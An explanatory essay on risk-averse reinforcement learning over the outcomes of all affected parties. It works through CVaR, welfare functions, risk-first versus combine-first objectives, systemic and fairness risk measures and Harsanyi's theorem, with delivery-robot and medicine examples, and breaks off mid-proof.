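# Risk aversion over the outcomes of everyone an AI agent affects

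## From one return to a list of everyone's outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, the agent learns to maximize its total reward. In risk-averse reinforcement learning, the agent gives extra weight to the attempts that go badly. This matters in fields such as medicine, finance and transport, where results that are good on average can still include a few disasters.

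The reward defines what counts as a bad outcome, and designers usually write it for one task or one client, so the agent's actions can help or harm other people without changing the reward. One proposed remedy gives each affected party (any person or group whose outcome depends on the agent's actions) a separate reward and applies risk aversion to the whole list of rewards. This combines two older tools, the risk measures banks use to limit losses and the welfare functions economists use to rank outcomes for a group of people. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether fairness concerns people's chances or their results, and that disagreement applies to this remedy too.

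### A delivery robot and its returns

Suppose a robot carries meals across a town. At each step, the robot is in a state, which consists of its position, the traffic around it and the time. It takes an action and ends up in a new state, which depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. One trip from the restaurant to the customer's door is an episode. The designer wants fast deliveries, so the robot receives 30 points at the door and loses one point for every minute on the way. The reward has no term for pedestrians.

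The return is the total reward of one episode. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it as

Z = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot's short trips need no discounting, so its return is simply 30 minus the minutes of the trip.

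Traffic changes from day to day, and one policy can therefore produce many different returns. The distribution of returns lists the possible values with their probabilities. Suppose the robot can learn either of two policies. On the main road the trip takes 18 minutes on three days out of four and 30 minutes on the fourth, when a level crossing closes. On a footpath through a crowded square it takes 21 or 22 minutes, equally often. As four equally likely outcomes, the returns are:

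- main road: 12, 12, 12, 0
- footpath: 9, 9, 8, 8

The standard objective is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over chance. The main road averages 9 and the footpath 8.5, so a robot with this objective takes the main road. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, call this objective risk-neutral. Under it, a loss of 12 points on one day in four counts as much as a loss of 3 points every day.

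### Risk measures and CVaR

A risk measure turns a distribution of possible outcomes into one number. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) defines the term broadly enough to include both the plain average and the worst case. Many measures lie between these two extremes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes one that passes the return through a curve that flattens as returns rise, so losing a point when the return is low counts more than gaining a point when it is high.

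The most popular is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which also serves as a standard measure in banking regulation. Its definition starts from the value at risk: VaR_β(Z) is the smallest number z such that the return is at or below z with probability at least β. CVaR at level α then averages these values over the bad end of the distribution:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_β(Z) dβ, with β running from 0 to α.

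CVaR is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 1, that share is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the ordinary mean. As α falls towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst case.

On the main road, the worst half of the outcomes is the 0 and one of the 12s, so CVaR at level 0.5 is 6. The worst quarter is the 0 alone, so CVaR at level 0.25 is 0. If the level includes only part of an outcome's weight, the formula counts only that part. At level 0.4, it gives the 0 a weight of 0.25 and the next outcome, a 12, a weight of 0.15, so CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 12) / 0.4 = 4.5.

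Godbout and Durand also give an equivalent form, in which CVaR is the lowest average you can get by changing the outcomes' probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. This explains why CVaR works as a kind of caution, since a robot that maximizes it plans as if its bad days were more common than they are. At level 0.5, a probability can at most double, so the two worst outcomes go from a quarter to a half each, the others drop to zero, and the average is again 6.

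At level α = 0.5, the footpath has a CVaR of 8 and the main road has a CVaR of 6. A robot that maximizes CVaR at this level therefore takes the footpath, giving up half a point of average return to avoid the risk of a closed crossing. With these numbers, even mild risk aversion is enough to change the robot's choice, since it prefers the footpath whenever α is below 5/6.

Some technical papers use different conventions from those above. Tu and colleagues number the levels the other way round, so their level 0.95 refers to the worst 5 per cent. The calculation above applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole trip, but Mortensen and Talebi study the alternative, in which the agent applies it again at every step to the rewards still to come. Applying it once can let an agent pass through dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole trip stays under control. Applying it at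 every step tends to make the agent more cautious, sometimes too cautious.

### A harm that the return leaves out

Suppose that on one of the four footpath trips, a 21-minute one, the robot knocks down a pedestrian and drives on. That trip's return is 9, as good as any on the footpath. The footpath's CVaR is still 8, and the risk-averse robot still prefers it. In this constructed case, risk aversion has moved the robot from a road where it hurt nobody to a footpath where it hurts someone on one trip in four. With other numbers, the punctual route might also be the safe one for pedestrians, but only by coincidence.

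Changing α does not fix this. A risk measure depends only on the return, so two policies with the same distribution of returns get the same value for every α, even if one injures nobody and the other injures someone on every trip. Setting α close to 0 only guards against the latest deliveries. This is an example of the omission problem. If no term of the objective includes a harm, that harm has no effect on the agent's choices, however risk-averse the agent is.

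Some harms to others do lower the return. If the collision delays the robot by a minute, the robot loses a point, so it will avoid hitting pedestrians only as much as it avoids waiting a minute at a red light. Risk aversion works much better where the reward already counts harm to the victim. Godbout and Durand mention a system that plans the path of a surgical instrument, where the shortest path may run too close to an artery. If damage to the artery lowers the return, a planner with a low α will tend to avoid that path.

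The omission problem is familiar in AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase on the way. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but only after thinking of that risk. *Be Considerate* (2021) focuses on people rather than objects. It argues that side effects matter largely because they harm others, and that the same effect may help one agent and harm another. This is a reason to record outcomes person by person, since a single penalty for "disturbance" doesn't distinguish those who gain from those who lose.

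Delivery robots have drawn such complaints. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a parking attendant, 73 at the time, who alleges that a Starship Technologies robot reversed into her at a university garage in 2023, knocked her down and fractured her spine. The report does not describe how Starship programs its robots, so the case is not evidence of a faulty reward, but it does illustrate how a robot can affect someone outside the transaction between its operator and its customer. A court may make a company pay for an injury, but this changes a robot's choices only if someone then changes the reward or the software.

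### One return for each affected party

The remedy begins by replacing the single reward with several. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward vector with one entry for each user of a system, such as the waiting time in each lane at a traffic light. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, set it out in general form. There are n affected parties, and party i has a reward function Rᵢ. Adding up Rᵢ over an episode gives that party's return Gᵢ, and the outcome vector is the list

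G = (G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ).

A policy now yields a distribution of lists instead of a distribution of single numbers. For the robot, the parties might be the operator, the customer and a pedestrian. On a common scale, the footpath trip with the collision could score (9, 8, 3), because the operator gets a quick trip, the customer gets a warm meal and the pedestrian has a bad fall. On a slower trip, where the robot stops to let the pedestrian pass, the list might be (7, 6, 6).

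Someone still has to decide whose outcomes go on the list. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* reports that a bus driver braked sharply when a Bolt delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light, and up to nine people on the bus were hurt. Few designers would have thought of standing bus passengers as people affected by a meal delivery, so it is unclear whether the vector solves the omission problem or only moves it to the choice of whom to list.

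### Welfare functions

An agent that must choose one policy needs a way to compare outcome vectors. A welfare function turns each vector into one number, so the agent can compare them. The table gives the common welfare functions and their values for the two trips.

| Welfare function | Rule | (9, 8, 3) | (7, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | add the entries | 20 | 19 |
| Minimum | take the lowest entry | 3 | 6 |
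| Nash welfare, as a product | multiply the entries | 216 | 252 |
| Nash welfare, as a geometric mean | n-th root of the product | 6 | 6.32 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | sort from lowest to highest, then take the weighted sum | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Power mean with p = −1 | see the formula below | 5.27 | 6.3 |

Of these, only the sum ranks the trip with the collision higher. It is also the closest to ordinary practice. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that the single reward used in training is often the sum of several parties' rewards, and that an agent can reach a high total while dividing it very unequally.

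Weng names three properties that a fair welfare function should have. It should treat identical parties identically, rise whenever one party gains and nobody loses, and rise when a better-off party gives something to a worse-off one without the two changing places. Economists call the third property the Pigou–Dalton principle. The sum lacks this property. Moving one point from the operator to the pedestrian turns (9, 8, 3) into (8, 8, 4), but the sum stays at 20. The minimum lacks the second property, because it stays at 3 if the customer's 8 becomes a 9. The minimum can also favor a small gain for one person over much larger gains for everyone else. Among a hundred people, it ranks an outcome of 1 for everybody above an outcome of 0 for one person and 100 for each of the rest.

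The generalized Gini function passes all three tests. Its formula is

w₁G₍₁₎ + w₂G₍₂₎ + … + wₙG₍ₙ₎,

where G₍₁₎ is the lowest entry, G₍₂₎ the next lowest, and the weights are positive and shrink from first to last. For (9, 8, 3) that is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.7. The weights belong to ranks and not to people, so whoever is worst off receives the largest one. Nearly equal weights bring the function close to the average, and a first weight that dwarfs the others brings it close to the minimum. Weng tried it on a simulated junction with eight lanes. Compared with a controller that minimized the average wait over all lanes, the Gini version raised that average from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps, about 1.5 per cent, and spread the waiting much more evenly. Weng presents the results as preliminary, and they come from a single junction, but the price of evenness there was small.

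The power means join several of the other functions into one family with a single dial, p:

M_p(G) = ((G₁^p + … + Gₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group exactly as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. For (9, 8, 3) the value falls from 6.67 at p = 1 to 6 at p = 0 and 5.27 at p = −1, with a limit of 3. The value never rises as p falls, so a lower p gives more weight to the worst-off. Kim and colleagues caution that a small change in p can sometimes produce a very different policy. They also assume that every reward is strictly positive. This assumption matters because a single zero makes the Nash product zero whatever the other parties receive, so a designer who scores a serious injury as 0 rather than 1 is making a much stronger choice.

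### The general objective

With a risk measure ρ and a welfare function W, the designer can build an objective in two ways:

ρ(W(G₁, …, Gₙ)) or W(ρ(G₁), …, ρ(Gₙ)).

The first combines the parties' outcomes within each episode and then assesses the risk of the combined score. The second assesses each party's risk separately and then combines the results. If there is only one party and W leaves a single number unchanged, both reduce to the objectives above, the standard robot's if ρ is the mean and the risk-averse robot's if ρ is CVaR. If there are several parties and ρ is the mean, the first is expected welfare, E(W(G)) (ESR in the technical literature), and the second is the welfare of expected returns, W(E(G)) (SER).

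Economists call an objective ex ante if it is based on each person's prospects before chance settles the result, and ex post if it is based on what people end up with. The welfare of expected returns is ex ante, and expected welfare is ex post.

The two forms can lead the robot to different routes. Suppose the operator and the pedestrian are the only parties, W is the minimum, and ρ is CVaR at level 0.5. The pedestrian's return is 3 on the trip with the collision and 6 on every other trip by either route. If the objective assesses each party's risk first, the main road scores 6 and the footpath 4.5, so the robot goes back to the main road. If it combines the parties' returns on each trip first, the main road scores 3 and the footpath 4.5, so the robot stays on the footpath, even though the pedestrian's injury now counts.

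## Assessing risk before or after combining people's outcomes

The robot's two routes show that the order in which a designer applies a risk measure and a welfare function can change the result. The designer therefore has to choose the order even after settling whose outcomes count, how cautious the agent should be and how much to favor the worst-off. That choice determines whether the agent guards against bad outcomes for each person or for the group as a whole.

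Tu and colleagues, whose examples come from engineering, call the two orders "robustify then scalarise" and "scalarise then robustify". Robustifying means replacing an uncertain quantity with its risk-adjusted value, and scalarising means turning a vector into one number. The first order gives the risk-first objective W(ρ(G₁), …, ρ(Gₙ)), and the second gives the combine-first objective ρ(W(G₁, …, Gₙ)).

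If ρ is the mean, the risk-first objective is the scalarised expected return (SER) and the combine-first objective is the expected scalarised return (ESR). Both names come from research on agents with several goals. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) use the SER form in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, where they value a policy by applying a function to its vector of expected returns.

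### Three policies for two patients

Suppose the robot carries medicine to two patients, Ann and Ben, who each need one dose. A patient's return is 1 with a dose and 0 without. Each day is in one of two equally likely states, and the robot can follow one of three policies:

- Fixed: the robot takes one dose over a bridge and always gives it to Ann. The outcome vector is (1, 0) in both states.
- Lottery: the robot takes one dose over the bridge and a coin toss decides who gets it. The outcome is (1, 0) or (0, 1).
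- Shared fate: the robot takes two doses through a ford, where the water ruins the whole load half the time. The outcome is (1, 1) or (0, 0).

| Objective | Order | Fixed | Lottery | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum of expectations | risk-first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected minimum | combine-first | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at 0.5 of the sum | combine-first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
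| Sum of personal CVaRs at 0.5 | risk-first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.5 over all person-state pairs | pooled | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy delivers one dose a day on average, so the expected sum is always 1 and a designer who uses it has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

Ann and Ben each have an even chance of a dose under both Lottery and Shared fate. A risk-first objective depends only on each person's own distribution, so it must give these two policies the same value. The score doesn't depend on whether the patients go without a dose on the same day or on different days.

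Fixed and Lottery, by contrast, both leave exactly one patient without a dose every day. A combine-first objective whose welfare function treats people alike must give these two the same value, even though Ben has no chance of a dose under Fixed and an even chance under Lottery.

The pooled objective in the last row combines the outcomes for all four pairs of person and state into one list. Every policy produces a list of two 1s and two 0s, so the three policies have equal values at every α. The same is true for any other risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes.

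### Jensen's inequality

The two rows with a minimum illustrate a general result. A welfare function is concave if its value at the average of two outcome vectors is at least the average of its two values. The minimum, the geometric mean, the generalized Gini function and the power means with p at or below 1 are all concave. For any such W, Jensen's inequality gives

E(W(G)) ≤ W(E(G)).

Expected welfare is therefore never higher than the welfare of expected returns. Under Lottery, expected welfare is 0, because every day somebody goes without. The welfare of expected returns is 0.5, because each patient's good and bad days average out before the minimum is taken. When welfare is the minimum, the two quantities are equal only if the same party is worst off, or tied for worst off, in every episode. Ben is always worst off under Fixed and the patients always tie under Shared fate, so the two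 quantities differ only under Lottery.

The gap can make randomizing worthwhile. Fixed and a policy that always serves Ben each score 0 on the minimum of expectations, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 0.5. Roijers and colleagues point out that the best policy may be random when the welfare function is nonlinear, whereas an agent with a single additive reward never needs to randomize.

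Combine-first objectives also require the designer to specify the welfare function more precisely. Nash welfare, for example, can be a product, a geometric mean or a sum of logarithms, and all three rank certain outcomes in the same way. Suppose one policy gives two people (2, 2) for certain and another gives them (1, 1) or (3, 3) with equal chances. The expected product is 4 for the first policy and 5 for the second, the expected geometric mean is 2 for both, and the expected sum of logarithms is about 1.39 for the first and 1.10 for the second. The agent therefore seeks risk under the product, is indifferent to it under the geometric mean and avoids it under the sum of logarithms. This cannot happen with the welfare of expected returns, because W is applied last, so formulas that rank outcomes the same way also rank policies the same way.

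### When the order makes no difference

Tu and colleagues list several cases in which both orders pick the same policies. The simplest combines the mean with a weighted sum, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) = w₁E(G₁) + … + wₙE(Gₙ).

An ordinary agent whose single reward is the sum of several parties' rewards is in this position. Its designer doesn't have to choose whether to assess risk before or after combining outcomes, but the objective also doesn't distinguish between Fixed, Lottery and Shared fate.

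The two orders also give the same result if the risk measure is the worst case and the welfare function is the minimum. In a grid of outcomes with a row for each person and a column for each state, the lowest number is the same whether one searches by rows or by columns. This combination is extremely cautious, because a state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one.

With value at risk, the two orders can disagree. Here, a patient's value at risk is the highest return the patient reaches with probability at least 0.5. Under Lottery this is 1 for both Ann and Ben, so the risk-first minimum is 1. The combine-first value is 0 because the two never get a dose on the same day. Tu and colleagues restore agreement by using a joint version of value at risk, which gives the levels that all parties reach together with the required probability. For Lottery it gives a set of two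 vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the minimum of either is 0. The orders agree here only because the risk measure is applied to the parties jointly from the start.

### Many uses or one use

When the order matters, Tu and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, the risk-first order for a design that will run many times, if only its aggregate performance matters, and the combine-first order for a design that will run once or must perform well on every run. If an engineer wants a room at 20 degrees and the heating produces 10 degrees on half the days and 30 on the rest, the expected temperature is 20 degrees, but the room is 10 degrees off every day. The rule extends earlier advice about SER and ESR. Tu and colleagues quote Roijers and colleagues as recommending SER when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes".

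This works for engineering goals such as cost and strength because one owner receives every entry of the vector on every run, so good runs can make up for bad ones. If the entries are people, repetition helps only those who take part repeatedly. Suppose Ann and Ben use Lottery every day, and W is the minimum of their total doses. After two days, there is an even chance that each has had one dose and an even chance that one has had both, so the expected minimum is 0.5, or 0.25 per day. After 100 days, the expected minimum is about 46, or 0.46 per day, which is close to the 0.5 that SER gives for a single day, so the many-use rule is a good approximation for this pair.

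Now suppose the robot serves two new patients every day. After 100 days, 100 people have had a dose and 100 have had none. The minimum of expectations is still 0.5. But although the robot has used the policy 100 times, each patient has been subject to it only once, so those who went without have had no second chance. Much the same is true of a delivery robot, which may meet most pedestrians only a few times.

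Repetition also fails to even out people's outcomes if the loss is irreversible, since a patient who dies on the first day gains nothing from later doses. It fails, too, if a single chance event determines who is at risk every day. Suppose a camera fault makes the robot miss either people in dark coats or people in light coats, and the designer doesn't know which. Each group has an even chance of being the one the robot misses, but that same group will be in danger on every trip.

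The rule therefore depends on how many independent and reversible draws each person gets. When that number is small, the rule favors the combine-first order, but it does not settle which order is right. Someone who thinks Ben is owed a fair chance will rank Lottery above Fixed even for a single day, which is the point of Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. Someone who ranks Shared fate above Lottery needs an argument about how people's results compare after the draw.

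The risk-first order has a practical advantage that Tu and colleagues call interpretability. It produces a risk-adjusted value for each party before anyone chooses a welfare function. Roijers and colleagues describe situations where this is useful, such as when a committee planning public transport cannot agree on weights but can still choose among concrete options. With the combine-first order, the committee has to agree on the welfare function before it can assess any risk.

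### A certain victim or a shared risk

A designer who wants to protect each person from bad luck might compute CVaR for each patient and add the results. At α = 0.5, this gives Fixed a value of 1 and Lottery a value of 0. CVaR leaves a certain return unchanged, so under Fixed, Ann, who always gets the dose, contributes 1 and Ben, who never does, contributes 0. Under Lottery, each patient has a good state and a bad state, and CVaR at this level counts only the bad one. Both therefore contribute 0, even though somebody gets a dose every day.

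The calculation combines Ann's bad state with Ben's, so the agent in effect plans for a day when both patients lose the coin toss, which never happens. Ben's loss under Fixed is certain, so CVaR adds no extra penalty to it.

Milder risk aversion makes this effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. For α between 0.5 and 1, Lottery scores 2 − 1/α, which is 0.75 at α = 0.8 and stays below Fixed's score of 1 until α reaches 1. At α = 0.5, if a patient's benefit is proportional to the dose, the agent would rather give Ann a tenth of a dose every day and throw the rest away than toss a coin for the whole dose.

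CVaR of the sum behaves differently. The total is 1 every day under Fixed and Lottery, so neither carries any risk for the group. Under Shared fate it is 2 or 0, CVaR at 0.5 counts only the 0, and the robot stays out of the ford. For any two people,

CVaR(G₁ + G₂) ≥ CVaR(G₁) + CVaR(G₂),

because each person's average outcome on the group's worst days is never lower than on that person's own worst days. The difference is the value of insurance. If Ann and Ben could split the dose after the coin toss, each would have half a dose for certain, and their personal CVaRs would add up to 1. Under Shared fate they have nothing to split on the bad day, so insurance doesn't help.

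The inequality is reversed when outcomes are combined by taking the minimum instead of the sum. The lowest outcome on any day is no higher than any one party's outcome, so the CVaR of the minimum is never higher than the minimum of the CVaRs. This is why the robot's main road scored 3 when outcomes were combined first and 6 when risk was assessed first.

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, have a name for the extra cost of the coin toss. They consider a regulator who must assign two losses, X and Y, to two financial institutions that use the same risk measure. Giving the larger loss to one of them outright is unfair, so the regulator tosses a fair coin. Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses that the institutions then face. The fairness premium is

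ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) − ρ(X) − ρ(Y),

where a higher ρ now means more risk. For a broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR, the premium is never negative. If a missing dose is a loss of 1, Fixed has a total risk of 0 + 1 = 1 and Lottery, at α = 0.5, has a total risk of 1 + 1 = 2, so the premium is 1. No additional medicine is lost, because X + Y is the same however the coin lands.

The institutions can reduce the premium by agreeing before the toss that whoever gets the smaller loss will pay an amount a to the other. With a = 0.5, each ends up with a loss of 0.5 and the premium falls to zero. Blier-Wong and colleagues make this an axiom, requiring that for any two losses, some transfer brings the premium to zero or arbitrarily close to it. CVaR satisfies the axiom, but value at risk does not. An average of two CVaRs at different levels can also fail, because each level needs a different transfer.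 In their example, where one loss is 0 and the other is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the best transfer still leaves a premium of 1/6.

Pedestrians cannot share an injury the way banks can share a loss by paying each other. The premium therefore remains for such harms, and an agent that adds up personal CVaRs will avoid it by choosing to harm one person for certain rather than letting a coin decide who is harmed. A combine-first objective based on total losses has no such premium, because the coin does not change the total.

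### Systemic risk measures

Bank regulators also have to choose whether to assess risk before or after combining outcomes. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* that the financial crisis exposed the weakness of applying a risk measure to one institution at a time, which misses how losses spread between institutions. A regulator who looks only at each bank's own distribution cannot tell a system where banks fail separately from one where they all fail together. The table shows a small version of this problem, since risk-first objectives give Lottery and Shared fate equal values.

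A systemic risk measure assigns one number to the risk of a whole system. *Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2020) divides these measures into "first aggregate then allocate" and "first allocate then aggregate". In the aggregate-first approach, a regulator combines the banks' results in each possible state of the world and then works out how much capital would make the total acceptable. In the allocate-first approach, the regulator adds capital to each bank before combining the results. Allocating first still accounts for simultaneous failures, unlike adding up the banks' separate risks, because the regulator combines the results state by state.

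According to *Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (2023), aggregating first can hide where the risk comes from, and assigning capital to each bank makes the source easier to find. For a robot, the counterpart of capital would be protection for a particular party, such as keeping farther from pedestrians. The mathematical difference between the two approaches may be smaller than it looks, because *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (2021) proves that in most relevant situations an allocate-first measure can be written in aggregate-first form.

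In *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures*, Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2018) study random allocations, in which a bank's share of the capital can depend on what happens. This resembles splitting the dose after the coin toss, and it also requires a resource that can move between the parties.

Other systemic measures are risk-first but add a penalty for inequality. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, apply one to classifiers, programs that sort cases such as loan applications into categories. They compute the risk ρᵢ of each component, and in the simplest version the system's risk is

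average of the ρᵢ + κ × average amount by which the ρᵢ exceed that average,

where components below the average count as an excess of zero and κ lies between 0 and 1. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty and presents it as a way to keep the units of a system at similar levels of risk.

The penalty does not always remove the bias towards making one person's loss certain. With missing doses as losses and CVaR at level 0.5, the personal risks under Fixed are 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Their average is 0.5 and the average excess is 0.25, so the system's risk is 0.5 + 0.25κ, which is at most 0.75, when κ = 1. Under Lottery both personal risks are 1, so there is no inequality to penalize and the system's risk is 1. Fixed therefore has the lower risk even with the largest penalty. With κ = 1, Lottery has the lower risk only if α is above 2/3, where the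 personal risk measure is mild enough for the penalty to outweigh the fairness premium.

### Risk measures across people

A risk measure can summarize how outcomes differ between people, instead of how they vary by chance. If someone draws one person at random from a population, the possible outcomes are those of everyone in it. CVaR at level α is then the average outcome of the worst-off α share of people. Williamson and Menon developed this idea in *Fairness risk measures* (2019), which applies it to a classifier's losses on different groups.

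According to Dentcheva and Tian, earlier work proved that every fairness risk measure satisfying certain natural axioms is coherent. For outcomes where more is better, a coherent measure never falls when every outcome improves, rises by c when every outcome rises by c, and doubles when every outcome doubles. Its value for a blend of two sets of outcomes is also at least the average of its values for the two sets. CVaR has all these properties.

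CVaR across people is closely related to the generalized Gini function. It gives equal weight to the worst-off fraction α of people and no weight to anyone else, so it does not rise when only better-off people gain. With two patients and α = 0.5, it is the minimum. Applying it to expected returns gives the minimum of expectations, while applying it to each day's outcomes and then averaging gives the expected minimum. A designer who adopts a fairness risk measure still has to choose whether to take expectations before or after applying it.

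Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use CVaR to test prediction models and connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off group. They look for the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole, which equals CVaR across people. The tester need not name the disadvantaged groups in advance. In a data set on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, prediction errors varied far more by age and race together than by either alone. The tester could cover patients aged 50 or older of every race by setting α at 5 per cent, the share of the smallest such group.

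Li and colleagues average the loss over everyone with the same attributes, then take the worst share. The choice of attributes therefore determines how much they average before applying the risk measure. If the attributes only identify Ann and Ben, the method gives the minimum of expectations. If they also include the state of the day, it gives the pooled objective in the last row of the table.

The economists Burgh and Melo (2026) apply the same idea to public policy in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*. They study a planner who decides who gets a college place, job training or a medical treatment. The planner computes the expected outcome for each type of person, then applies a risk measure across types. If the measure depends only on the distribution of welfare, it is anonymous, meaning that its value stays the same when well-off and badly-off people swap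 places.

Averaging within a type can hide individual losses. If Ann and Ben have the same recorded characteristics, their type receives half a dose on average under Fixed, so the policy scores 0.5 at every α even though Ben never gets a dose. Burgh and Melo prove that the best value the planner can reach when assessing risk person by person is never higher than the best value by types, and is lower by at most K₀. K₀ limits how far any individual can fall below their type's average, so the guarantee is weak where individual results vary widely.

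In Burgh and Melo's application to data on college attendance, risk aversion moved places towards people with lower welfare, even though the planner gave no group special weight. In data from a job-training experiment, it left the assignment unchanged. They also show that if one policy does at least as well as another for the worst-off α share of people at every α, every measure in their class ranks it at least as high. The measures can disagree only if one policy is better for the very worst-off and the other is better for people who are better off.

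Testing fairness also takes less data with CVaR than with the worst case. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, consider an auditor who checks whether a model serves any group much worse than average. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, and the data needed to test the largest gap grows in proportion to that number. The data needed for a CVaR-based test grows at most with the square root of that number, which is 32. The CVaR test needs less data because it tolerates poor service to a small share of the groups.

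### The dual form and dilution

The dual form of CVaR shows how much one person can count. Applied to chance, it let the agent plan as if bad days were up to 1/α times as common as they are. Applied to people, it is equivalent to having an imaginary adversary reweight them to make the average outcome look as bad as possible. The adversary can multiply each person's weight by at most 1/α, and the weights must still add up to 1. Burgh and Melo prove this form for their planner, and Li and colleagues show that the adversary's best move is to multiply the weights of the worst-off share α by 1/α and give everyone else zero weight.

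Suppose an agent affects 1,000 people, and one of them suffers a loss of 100 while the others lose nothing. The mean loss is 0.1. At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply the victim's weight by 20, from 1/1,000 to 1/50, so the CVaR loss is 2. This is also the average loss of the 50 worst-off people, 49 of whom lose nothing. The CVaR loss would be the same if 50 people lost 2 each. If everyone lost 3, it would be 3, so the agent would accept one person's loss of 100 to spare everyone a loss of 3.

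This dilution grows with the population. Among a million people, at the same α, the loss of 100 gives a CVaR loss of 0.002. To count one victim's loss in full, the designer must set α no higher than 1 divided by the number of people, which makes CVaR across people equal to the largest individual loss. A low α also makes the objective harder to learn from data. In Burgh and Melo's analysis, the guaranteed limit on the planner's error grows in proportion to 1/α, so at an α of 5 per cent it is 20 times the limit for a risk-neutral planner.

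Chance can dilute the loss a second time. Suppose the same one of the 1,000 people suffers the loss, but only on one day in ten. Pooling all the person-state pairs gives a CVaR loss of 0.2 at α = 0.05. If the agent instead computes each person's CVaR over days first, that person's CVaR loss is the full 100, because the loss occurs on all of their worst 5 per cent of days. Taking CVaR across people then gives 2.

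If the victim on each bad day is instead drawn at random from all 1,000 people, each person's risk of losing 100 is one in 10,000, and each personal CVaR is 0.2. CVaR across these values is also 0.2, so this risk-first objective ranks the random victim as better than the known one. Adding up the personal CVaRs reverses the ranking, since the total is 100 for the known victim and 200 for the random one. A combine-first objective that takes CVaR across people each day and then across days gives 2 in both cases.

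## Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection about fair chances

Fixed and Lottery both leave one patient without a dose every day, but Lottery gives Ben a chance of getting one. Economists have argued since the late 1950s over whether that chance should matter to a planner, meaning anyone who ranks prospects on behalf of a whole society. The debate centers on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who started from assumptions that most economists already accepted and concluded that a planner has no reason to toss the coin.

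### The aggregation theorem

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A person maximizes expected utility if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. The most important one here is independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better.

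The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann's utility is 0 for no dose and 1 for a full dose. If she is indifferent between half a dose for certain and a 0.7 chance of a full dose, then half a dose has utility 0.7 for her.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that every individual maximizes expected utility, that the planner does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner's value for any prospect p is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

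W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Mongin (1994) calls Harsanyi's theorem one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Under Harsanyi's original condition, some weights could be zero or negative. The full ex ante Pareto principle allows all the weights to be positive. It strengthens Harsanyi's condition by also requiring the planner to prefer a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

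### Why the result is a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Their example uses fruit, but medicine works just as well. Let V be the planner's value for an outcome, with V(0, 0) = 0 when neither patient gets anything and V(1, 1) = 1 when both get a full dose. The aim is to find V(a, s), the value of giving Ann something with utility a and Ben something with utility s. Compare two coin tosses:

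- Together: heads gives (a, s) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Apart: heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, s).

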